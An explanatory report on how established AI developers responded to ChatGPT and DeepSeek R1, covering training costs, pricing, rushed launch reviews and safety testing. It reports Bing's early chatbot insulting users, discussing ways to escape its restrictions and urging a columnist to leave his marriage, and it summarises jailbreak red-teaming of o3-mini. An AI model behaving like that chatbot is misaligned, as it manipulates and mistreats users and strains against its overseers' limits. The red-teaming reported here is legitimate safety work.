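# How established AI developers responded to DeepSeek R1 and other disruptive rivals

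## DeepSeek R1 and the choices it gave established developers

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. On tests of mathematics and programming, it scored about as well as o1, the leading reasoning model from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. DeepSeek charged less than 4% of OpenAI's price for o1 and let anyone download R1, alter it and sell access to it. Within two weeks, American chip stocks had fallen sharply, and the companies R1 threatened most had begun to respond with price cuts, new models and public arguments that the release was less significant than it seemed.

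AI developers had faced a similar shock before, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. They faced others when Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025 and when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Each time, an incumbent, meaning a developer that already has a leading model and many customers, had to decide how to respond to a challenger, the firm whose release prompted the decision. A challenger can be a newcomer or an old rival. Some challengers are also mavericks, which break the industry's habits on price, openness or caution. DeepSeek broke at least those on price and openness on the same day.

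### The company and its model

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in 2015 and started DeepSeek in 2023. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces much of DeepSeek's strength to the fund. By mid-2022, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced for AI, and only four other companies in China owned that many.

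A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two stages. In pre-training, which takes most of the computing, they adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. In post-training, they adapt the model to make it useful. A reasoning model is one whose post-training leads it to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it gives an answer. The extra text takes more computing time on every question but improves accuracy on problems that require several steps. OpenAI brought the approach to market with o1 in September 2024 and kept its method secret. Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025) says that R1 did openly what OpenAI had been doing privately.

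Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the recipe. They started from V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model of December 2024, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned a reward for a correct answer in the right format. The training algorithm then compared every attempt with the others in its group:

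advantage of attempt i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right attempt gets roughly +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like the right attempts and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones. This is reinforcement learning, and it doesn't require anyone to show the model how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, the experimental version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American competition for high school students. Its answers also grew longer, presumably because attempts that included checking were more often right. R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, so the team added readable examples and further rounds of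 training to produce R1.

DeepSeek could catch up with o1 in about four months because this kind of training was new and large gains were still cheap to get, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis.

### What came out on 20 January

DeepSeek (2025) announced performance "on par with OpenAI-o1". That was fair on mathematics, where R1 scored 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on the 2024 AIME and 97.3% to 96.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and by 47.0% to 30.1% on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. This was not a head-to-head test, because researchers in mainland China had trouble accessing o1 and DeepSeek took its scores from OpenAI's own reports. DeepSeek's table shows o1 ahead on several benchmarks, so Patel and colleagues overstated their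 complaint that DeepSeek left out those on which R1 trailed. On 24 January, R1 also shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

DeepSeek released R1's weights, the model's trained parameters, under an MIT licence that lets others run, modify and use the model commercially without a fee. It also allowed customers to train other models on R1's outputs, which most developers forbid in their terms, and published six smaller models made that way. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) point out in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that open weights without the training data fall short of true open source. The difference hardly matters to a competitor, because the weights are enough to put the model on sale.

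Rivals had some warning of R1. *Reasoning Revealed*, a newsletter article on the earlier R1-lite preview, reported that R1-lite did about as well as the preview version of o1 on several tests and that DeepSeek had promised an open release without naming a date.

### The prices

Developers who build products on a model usually access it through an API, a connection to the maker's servers, and pay per million tokens sent and received. VentureBeat compared R1's prices with o1's, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the American developer Anthropic's main model and did not reason at length before answering. The last column shows the monthly bill for a hypothetical firm that sends a model 100,000 questions a month, each with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, for a total of 200 million input and 100 million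 output tokens.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Month's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | $329 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,100 |
| OpenAI o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 | $9,000 |

o1 costs about 27 times as much as R1 however the firm uses them. The saving over Claude depends on how many tokens R1 uses, because a reasoning model's intermediate steps count as output. If R1 needs 4,000 tokens for an answer that Claude gives in 1,000, R1's bill rises to $986, and Claude costs a little over twice as much instead of six times as much.

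SemiAnalysis later found that DeepSeek's low price came with worse service. The company handled many users at once on each group of chips, which made replies slow, and it limited how much text the model could take in. Other hosts had the model's weights too, and they let users enter more than two and a half times as much text at the same price. Incumbents could therefore still face cheap competition from R1 if DeepSeek raised its prices or went out of business, because others could keep selling the model for little more than the rent of the chips.

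### What the training cost

Two figures for the cost of R1 are in circulation, and they cover different work. The larger, from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), is $5.576 million for the final training run of the base model, V3. That run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This is the "$6 million" in the January headlines. The smaller figure is $294,000 for the step from V3 to R1, which took 147,000 chip-hours at the same assumed rent. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek disclosed this figure only in September 2025, when a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature*. The two figures add up to about $5.87 million.

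Neither figure is the cost of developing R1. The V3 report states that its figure excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers change one component at a time to see what it contributes. On the day of the market fall, the investor Gavin Baker quoted that exclusion in Fortune (2025) and called the $6 million figure wildly misleading. *How DeepSeek Did It* lists salaries, data and failed runs as further omissions. The $294,000 figure excludes DeepSeek's preparatory tests on a smaller model. The rent is also notional because, as Data Center Dynamics noted, DeepSeek did not rent its servers.

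Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are far higher. Patel and colleagues put its spending on hardware at well over $500 million and the total capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that the chips cost about $1 billion and concluded, in remarks quoted by BGR, that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different from US AI labs". These estimates rely on unconfirmed chip counts. They also cover more than the cost of R1, because High-Flyer uses the same machines for trading and DeepSeek will train later models on them.

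A fair comparison is between the costs of final training runs. Taboga cites estimates of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1. Amodei gave a few tens of millions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained at least nine months before. Sonnet was the closer rival, and DeepSeek's run cost several times less. However, Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a quarter each year anyway. Bruegel reports Amodei's estimate that DeepSeek's net efficiency gain was about fourfold after accounting for V3's weaker performance, which is in line with that trend. CSIS also found DeepSeek's improvements consistent with earlier trends. *Olmo 3 (2025)*, the technical report on another open model, gives training time instead of a dollar figure. The run took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, using a settled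 recipe and no new research ideas.

### Why the market fell a week late

Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Its shares fell 17% on 27 January, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value. According to Taboga, the main index of semiconductor stocks fell 9.1% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.0%.

Almost nothing about the model changed in the week before January 27. Its weights, prices and test scores had been public since the 20th, and the $5.576 million training cost figure since December. During that week, evidence emerged that people wanted the product, and outsiders published analyses of what it implied. By the 27th, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Many investors concluded from the app's popularity and the very low training cost that the industry would need far fewer chips than forecasts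 assumed.

People inside the industry were calmer. A researcher at a leading American company told the journalist Garrison Lovely of The Obsolete Newsletter that the results were within the range they would expect from ordinary progress. A month earlier, Google had released a reasoning model that cost less than R1 and did better on the three benchmarks Google published, but few people outside the field noticed. CSIS argues that the real surprise was that the advance came from a Chinese company. A challenger's effect on incumbents therefore depends on public attention as well as on its model's capabilities.

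Share prices fell during earnings season, and Taboga does not attribute the falls to R1 alone. The prices also give little direct evidence about the established developers, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares. Shares in Meta, which gave its models away and earned its money from advertising, rose 1.9%. Nvidia's shares had recovered most of their loss by February.

### What an incumbent can do

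The simplest response is to cut prices. A developer can do this overnight and reverse it later, but somebody has to bear the cost. Lovely argues that if American companies had already made their models as efficient as DeepSeek's, they had been earning healthy margins, and a price cut would reduce those margins. A developer can also keep the price of its best model and release a smaller, cheaper one.

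An established developer can release its next model sooner, so that customers compare the challenger with something newer. Or it can publish open weights to win back programmers who want a model they can run and modify themselves, though it can't recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them.

R1's licence also let companies with data centres host the model without paying a licence fee and charge customers for the computing. This option suits a cloud provider, which earns money whichever model the customer picks, much better than it suits a company whose only product is its own model.

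Developers can also reframe a challenger's release by publicly describing it in a way that changes what people think it shows. Amodei's cost comparison did this, as did a post by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource once it becomes cheaper to use. Reframing costs almost nothing, and the account it gives can be true.

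Finally, an incumbent can ignore the challenger, which means keeping its prices, release schedule and safeguards as they were. Matching a challenger means responding in kind on at least one of price, release date, openness or level of safeguards. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper acknowledges that attackers can get dangerous content out of the model and that further training by users could remove its protections. An incumbent under pressure from such a rival may be tempted to put less effort into safety too.

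Firms combine these responses. Their actions are better evidence than their statements, because a chief executive may say that nothing has changed in the same week that the company lowers its prices.

### Judging whether a release came early

Accelerated releases are much harder to identify than price cuts or open weights, because nobody can observe when a model would have launched without the challenger. Mercer and colleagues described OpenAI's 31 January release of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, as a response to DeepSeek, but they also wrote that it was too early to tell whether DeepSeek had made OpenAI rush its next release.

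A launch soon after R1's release is weak evidence of a response to it, because these companies launch things often. If a developer makes ten notable launches a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls within any given fortnight is about one in three.

The best evidence of whether a developer sped up a launch in response to a challenge is a launch date it announced beforehand, because that date cannot have been a response. Launching on that date counts against acceleration, and launching well ahead of it counts in favour. A promise to launch in "the coming weeks" is weaker evidence. The date of the challenge is also uncertain, because a developer that took the R1-lite preview seriously could have changed its plans before January.

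It helps to know whether the model was already finished, which published test scores or outside testers' existing access can show. A finished model might well have come out soon in any case, but a company can bring forward only a finished model at a few days' notice, because training a leading model takes longer than a week. The time saved has to come from the work between training and launch, such as preparing the product, finding enough chips to serve the model, and testing it for dangerous behaviour. The testing window is the time evaluators have with a model before its release. Developers report the test results in a system card, which Google calls a model card, and the dates in these documents sometimes show how long the testing window was.

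Insiders' accounts can describe the decision itself. A leaked memo that moves a launch date is about as direct as evidence gets. An anonymous complaint about haste is weaker, since employees may see only one part of the work or hold a grudge. It is more credible when several people give the same dates.

The company's denial should also be weighed, though a developer has an obvious motive to deny that it rushed the release of a safety-tested product. A denial without details is weak evidence, but if the company points to an earlier decision or a fixed date, outsiders can check that.

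## Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the following spring an estimated 100 million people were using it each month. Google had the most to lose, because a chatbot that answers questions directly can replace a search engine. It already had a comparable chatbot but had chosen not to release it. Microsoft, by contrast, had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and planned to use OpenAI's technology to win search users from Google. Both companies released a chatbot to the public within four months of ChatGPT's launch. Reporters obtained internal documents from both, so the evidence of how they responded goes beyond launch dates.

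### Why Google had held back

Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, in 2017. Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020. The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reported that the company thought Meena too risky to release, citing three people who knew about the decision. Google followed Meena with LaMDA. In December 2022, Grant and Metz wrote in the same newspaper that LaMDA could rival ChatGPT.

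According to Entrepreneur, an employee asked at a company-wide Google meeting that month whether keeping LaMDA private had been a "missed opportunity". Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". Language models mix invented statements with true ones, and people use Google to look up facts. OpenAI had no such reputation to protect and could accept complaints in exchange for growth.

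Google also had a financial reason to wait. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and it earns much of that when people click on advertisements beside their search results. Someone who gets a full answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on anything. According to Search Engine Land, which summarised reporting by The Wall Street Journal, a program that condensed millions of websites into one paragraph could also deprive those sites of visitors and worsen Google's disputes with publishers. Because safety and profit both favoured waiting, Google's restraint before ChatGPT is weak evidence of how much it would give up for safety alone.

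Internal review also slowed Google. A council of executives examined sensitive technology, and the Responsible Innovation group, under Jen Gennai, checked products against the company's published AI principles. A former employee told Bloomberg for *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) that engineers often struggled to get access to Google's most advanced models. But these checks had gaps. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products, and Google had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in the winter of 2020 to 2021.

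Executives have since given the simpler explanation that the product wasn't good enough. ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* reports that John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said in early 2023 that Google had hesitated because it didn't think the chatbot was "really ready for a product yet". That is compatible with Dean's answer, because how good a chatbot has to be before release depends on how much its owner fears its mistakes.

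### The code red

Less than a month after ChatGPT appeared, Google's management declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved several teams onto AI products, and the company planned to unveil 20 of them in 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). Grant and Metz, working from a memo and an audio recording, reported that the reassigned staff included people from Trust and Safety, which deals with abuse of Google's products. Some of them may have been vetting the new products rather than building them.

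Google also changed how it approved launches. An internal presentation described a fast-track review, the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who check for fairness and ethical problems to approve AI products more quickly. Development teams would do some of the reviewing themselves, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful.

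At a meeting with the executives on the review council, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, said that releasing AI was the company's priority and asked them to fast-track projects. Some said they would keep to their safety standards. The New York Times reported this from a recording of Gennai describing the meeting to her staff.

Gennai held the other meeting in December, with the Responsible Innovation group. Google gave each product a readiness score in several categories, and Gennai said some of the required scores could be lowered. Child safety would stay at 100%, but for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, a product might launch at "80, 85 percent, or something" instead of 99%. Bloomberg doesn't explain how Google calculated the score. If it were the share of test answers that passed, the new threshold would allow 15 to 20 bad answers in every hundred instead of one.

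Employees also told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's shortcomings as long as the company called it an "experiment". Google called its chatbot an "experiment" when it released it.

### Three days in February

On 6 February 2023, Pichai announced Google's chatbot, Bard, in the blog post *An important next step on our AI journey*. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA that needed less computing power, so Google could offer it to more people and collect more feedback. At first, only "trusted testers" could use it, with a public release planned for the following weeks.

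Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, the next day. It opened the chatbot to a limited group, started a waitlist and promised to expand access to millions of people within weeks (Microsoft, 2023). The chatbot used a new OpenAI model more powerful than the one in ChatGPT. Microsoft revealed in March that the model was GPT-4.

Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value in one day after a promotional video for Bard included the false answer that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Conversation pointed out that the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken them. Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that the shares fell as much as 9% during the day, and also blamed a company event that had failed to impress.

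Investors can't have been comparing the two chatbots' accuracy very carefully. Microsoft's shares had risen 3% on its announcement, and on 14 February OnMSFT carried a report that the Bing demonstration had also been full of mistakes, which people had been slower to spot. Still, the fall in Google's shares supported Dean's concern about reputation, since one wrong sentence in an advertisement had helped cause it.

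It is less clear whether Bard itself came early. ITPro noted that outsiders had expected a launch in May, and a Google employee told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its AI projects and was "trying to respond super quickly". But in 2025 Pichai said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Bard reached the public less than four months after ChatGPT, so if Pichai was counting from ChatGPT's release, the time saved was small. He also had an obvious interest in suggesting that Google had never been far behind. The changes to the approval process are much better evidence of a response than Bard's launch date.

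### What Microsoft knew about Sydney

Microsoft was testing its own chatbot before ChatGPT's public release, so the product was not a response to ChatGPT in the same sense. Satya Nadella saw an early version of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and pushed every product team to adopt the technology. Late that summer, Microsoft and OpenAI began "red teaming" the model, having experts deliberately try to get harmful answers out of it. By November, Microsoft was testing a Bing chatbot in India under the name Sydney. ChatGPT may still have increased the urgency, because some Microsoft employees worried that it would overshadow Bing.

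About ten months before Google released Bard, Microsoft's ethicists and other employees wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest technology ethics teams to other groups, and laid off the rest the following March. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told The New York Times that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

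OpenAI urged Microsoft to go more slowly, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Engadget summarises in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. OpenAI was concerned that the model needed more training and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre replies would take time.

The most specific warning came from a user in India, who complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that Sydney was rude and had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not authenticate the replies, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, Willison (2023) found that the thread showed all the bad behaviour users met after the February launch. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that the company spent months adjusting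 its models to fix such replies.

There is also a dispute about who approved the Indian tests. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release, and Microsoft cites the board's review of GPT-4 as an example of that process. A later New Yorker investigation found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance. Microsoft first denied that the tests used GPT-4 and then confirmed it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Both accounts can be true if the board reviewed the model after the tests had begun, though the review would then have come too late to protect the people in them.

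### How the chatbot behaved and what Microsoft changed

Within days of the launch, users were posting strange conversations with Bing. Fortune (2023) describes one in which a user asked when the new Avatar film was showing. Bing replied that the film wasn't out yet, claiming that 12 February 2023 came before 16 December 2022. In other conversations, Bing argued with users and discussed ways to escape its restrictions. It also tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage.

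Bing's design helps to explain this. Each time a user wrote a message, Bing sent it to the model along with the recent conversation, search results and a "metaprompt", a set of standing instructions from Microsoft. As a chat grew longer, the model had more earlier text to respond to. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week, that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also tended to copy the user's tone, so a hostile or emotional exchange could escalate.

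Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. After the fifth, they had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. The company said only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. That is still a lot for a product meant for millions of people, about 10,000 in every million conversations.

Users asked for longer conversations, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six chats per session and 60 per day. Windows Central later reported limits of 15 and 150 in *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

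### Bard goes public

Google had six more weeks to consider Bard. In February, nearly 7,000 employees viewed a colleague's internal message, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Staff who tried the chatbot before its release found that a pilot who followed its landing instructions would often have crashed. One said its answers on scuba diving would probably result in serious injury or death.

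In March, two reviewers from Gennai's group assessed Bard and recommended that Google block its release. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai said that reviewers weren't supposed to advise on whether to launch an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders, who decided to go ahead with a limited release.

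Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Employees disagreed about whether this was reckless, and some told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

### Whether public release was a good test

Both companies defended themselves by arguing that limited release was part of the testing. Microsoft wrote after the first week that building a product like Bing "can't be done solely in the lab". Its account of its safety work, *The new Bing* (2023), explains that red teams can find particular faults, but that users will have millions of different conversations. Limiting the number of early users would let the company see how people misused the product and fix it before a wider release. Google likewise said it would combine outside feedback with its own testing.

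This argument has some merit. Microsoft learned from the preview that long sessions were a problem, and it responded within ten days. Bing's most notorious replies were more bizarre than dangerous, and the waitlist limited how many people saw them.

But the Indian user had described the hostility eleven weeks before the launch, so it wasn't first discovered in the preview. At most, Microsoft learned from the preview what triggered the hostility and that months of adjustments hadn't worked. Microsoft could also have found the remedy without public use, because a cap on chat length is simple to build. It could have launched with a low cap and raised it as evidence came in, but it launched with none and added one after the bad publicity.

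The defence is even weaker for Bard, because Google's own staff had already found the dangerous advice and the company didn't need the public to find it. User feedback would also be a poor way to catch such errors. Microsoft reported that 71% of the ratings for Bing's answers were a "thumbs up", but a person who doesn't know how to dive can't tell that a confident answer about diving is wrong.

A staged release works as a safeguard only if bad results can stop the next stage. In their launch announcements, neither company said what level of failure would stop the rollout, and Microsoft had promised access for millions before the first results were in. A March 2023 email suggests how some executives saw the trade-off. Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that point about "things that can be fixed later", because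 the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run. He wrote this after Bing's launch, so it can't explain that decision, but it shows that he held this view even after Sydney's failures.

### The cost of waiting

Google already had the technology to answer ChatGPT. Bard ran on a model family that Google had unveiled in 2021, and Gennai's team had already documented the risks of chatbots, including false information and emotional dependence. Google added filters and disclaimers before the release, but its reviewers still thought the product wasn't ready. The company's leaders, who had withheld Meena in 2020, released Bard anyway. The biggest change was that waiting had become riskier, because a rival now had the users and the attention.

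Anthropic had also held back before ChatGPT. In remarks that Transformer quotes from Wired, Amodei later said that this "was costly to us" and probably right in that one instance, but that a company that kept waiting while competitors released better models would "lose and stop existing". In the same issue, Transformer criticised Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, by then arguably the best model in the world, without a safety report.

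## OpenAI after DeepSeek R1

R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1 at about a twenty-seventh of the price. Sam Altman first responded in public on 28 January 2025, the day after chip shares fell. In posts that BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) reprints, he called R1 "an impressive model, particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price". He said OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models" and that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". He also promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning launch them earlier.

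Altman also wrote that computing power mattered more than ever to OpenAI's mission. Many investors had just concluded the opposite from R1. OpenAI had good reason to want to change their minds, because the White House had announced Stargate, a huge data-centre project for the company, the week before.

The promise included no product names or dates. BGR guessed that it was related to o3, the reasoning model OpenAI had previewed in December.

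### Whether o3-mini came early

OpenAI released o3-mini, the small version of o3, three days after Altman's post. WIRED's sources said the launch came ahead of plan, but the public dates mostly contradict this.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI previews o3 and o3-mini, and Altman plans o3-mini for "around the end of January" |
| 4 January 2025 | Outsiders get a near-final version to attack |
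| 17 January | Altman says o3-mini is final and about two weeks from launch |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 21 January | Safety testers at two Spanish universities start their runs |
| 23 January | Altman promises o3-mini to free users |
| 26 January | Altman promises ChatGPT Plus subscribers 100 messages a day |
| 27 January | Chip shares fall |
| 28 January | Altman promises to "pull up some releases" |
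| 29 January | The Spanish testers finish their runs |
| 31 January | OpenAI launches o3-mini, with 150 messages a day for Plus subscribers |

In December, a month before R1, Quartz reported that OpenAI planned to launch o3-mini in late January. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* describes a 17 January post in which Altman thanked outside safety testers and said OpenAI was starting the release process. OpenAI launched the model on 31 January, and Warren's *OpenAI launches new o3-mini reasoning model with a free ChatGPT version* described the launch as on time. *Reasoning in High Gear* reports that OpenAI maintained it had kept to its original schedule, and a spokesman said the goal had always been January.

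This is a strong defence, because OpenAI announced its plan before R1 came out. At most, R1 moved the launch by a few days. The announced timeline of "about two weeks" could have run into February, and BGR, writing just before the launch, thought the following week would still fit the plan. If OpenAI had planned to launch on 5 February and then chosen 31 January, WIRED's sources would be right, and the spokesman would be wrong to say that the goal had always been January.

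The safety testing also began before R1. According to o3-mini's system card, which OpenAI (2025) published on launch day, the security company Gray Swan opened a near-final version of the model to the public on 4 January for "jailbreaking", or writing prompts that get around a model's refusals. On average, 3.6% of users' attacks succeeded, about the same as for o1-mini, the small model that o3-mini replaced, but almost twice the 1.9% for o1. The red-teaming results and two tests of persuasion came from the near-final version, which differed from the released model only by small changes in post-training. OpenAI ran all the other tests on the final model.

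Some of the outside testing, however, continued until two days before the launch. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, used a program to write 10,080 harmful requests covering 14 subjects, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. A second model sorted the replies, and the researchers checked those it marked as unsafe or couldn't classify. They confirmed 87 unsafe replies, fewer than one in a hundred. They ran their first requests on 21 January, four days after Altman had thanked the testers, and their last on 29 January.

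That left OpenAI little time to act on the researchers' findings. An OpenAI filter had apparently blocked 4,491 of the requests, or 45%, before they reached the model. The researchers didn't know whether the public version would have the same filter, so they advised OpenAI to rerun those requests if the filter was absent. But OpenAI had announced the launch window before R1 came out, so R1 doesn't explain the tight schedule.

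R1 may have had more effect on the terms of the launch. On 26 January, Altman promised Plus subscribers 100 messages a day, but five days later they got 150. The market fall and Altman's promise to speed up came between those dates, which suggests that OpenAI wanted to make a more generous offer, though it may also have found more computing capacity than it expected.

There is little support for the claim that OpenAI brought o3-mini forward. When Altman promised to "pull up some releases", o3-mini was already due within days, so he was either talking about other products or presenting an existing plan as a response to R1.

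### What o3-mini cost

OpenAI charged $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini. McKay's *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini, Bringing Smarter, Faster, and Cheaper Reasoning AI* put these prices 93% below o1's, and Kowatek's *OpenAI launches o3-mini, its latest ‘reasoning’ model* put them 63% below o1-mini's. The o1-mini prices below are calculated from that 63%. The last column uses the same hypothetical firm as before, which sends 200 million tokens a month and receives 100 million.

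| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Month's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 | $9,000 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | about $3.00 | about $12.00 | about $1,800 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 | $660 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | $329 |

OpenAI came much closer to R1's price but still charged twice as much. The gap was wider for cached input, which is text that a customer sends repeatedly and the developer can process more cheaply. Kowatek gives prices per million cached tokens of $0.55 for o3-mini and $0.14 for R1. But if o3-mini solved a problem with half as many output tokens as R1, most of the price difference would disappear.

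OpenAI did not cut o1's price. According to OpenAI (2025), o3-mini at its medium setting matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science, so customers with those needs could get similar results for 7% of the price. Others still had reason to pay for o1 because it could interpret images, which o3-mini couldn't, and was more accurate on factual questions. On a test of facts about people, o1 answered 55% correctly and o3-mini 22%. The price difference let OpenAI compete for the customers most likely to try R1 without giving everyone else a discount.

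It is hard to say how much of the reduction was due to DeepSeek. None of Altman's January posts, as BGR recounts them, included an API price, so outsiders can't compare the final price with an earlier plan. OpenAI also said it had cut its price per token by 95% since launching GPT-4, and a cheaper successor to o1-mini would have continued that trend.

Free access is slightly more likely to have been a response to R1. Until 31 January, OpenAI had never given free ChatGPT users a reasoning model, while DeepSeek's app offered one at no charge. Altman promised free access on 23 January, after R1's release but before the market fall, so he could have been reacting to the model itself. Microsoft made o1 free to all users of Copilot, its AI assistant, a few days before the o3-mini launch, as TechYes noted. This was awkward for OpenAI, because its largest partner was giving away a model that ChatGPT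 users had to pay for.

### Deep research and its late system card

On 2 February, two days after o3-mini, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. It ran on an early version of the full o3. At first, only subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan could use it, for up to 100 queries a month. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reported a score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions. R1 scored 9.4% and o1 9.1%, though neither had the web access or programming tools that deep research used.

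OpenAI didn't publish a system card at launch. The launch page said the company would conduct "even more rigorous testing" in the following weeks and expected to offer the product to Plus subscribers in about a month. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, asked whether this meant that OpenAI had run automated tests but no red teaming. A day after the launch, the company added a note to the page saying that it had tested the model before release and rated it Medium risk, and that a system card would follow when Plus subscribers got access. Transformer also got some information about the tests by asking.

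The rating mattered because of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities. The framework grades risks as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and at the time OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with its safeguards in place.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *We’re in Deep Research*, objected that OpenAI had effectively released o3 and that outsiders could not check whether it was safe. The company told him that it owed the public a safety report only when it offered a new model to Plus subscribers, free users or API customers. Mowshowitz replied that anyone could pay $200, and that the decision went against the spirit of OpenAI's promises to governments to publish safety information about significant new models. He had some sympathy for the view that Deep Research was mostly harmless because it was slow and allowed few queries. But he thought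 the release wasn't very limited with respect to the biggest dangers, and he worried about how OpenAI would behave under greater pressure.

OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. The card repeats that the company ran its main tests before the Pro release. It adds that those tests revealed ways to improve the testing, and that OpenAI did more human and automated checks before giving more people access. Some of the testing therefore took place after the first customers had started using the product.

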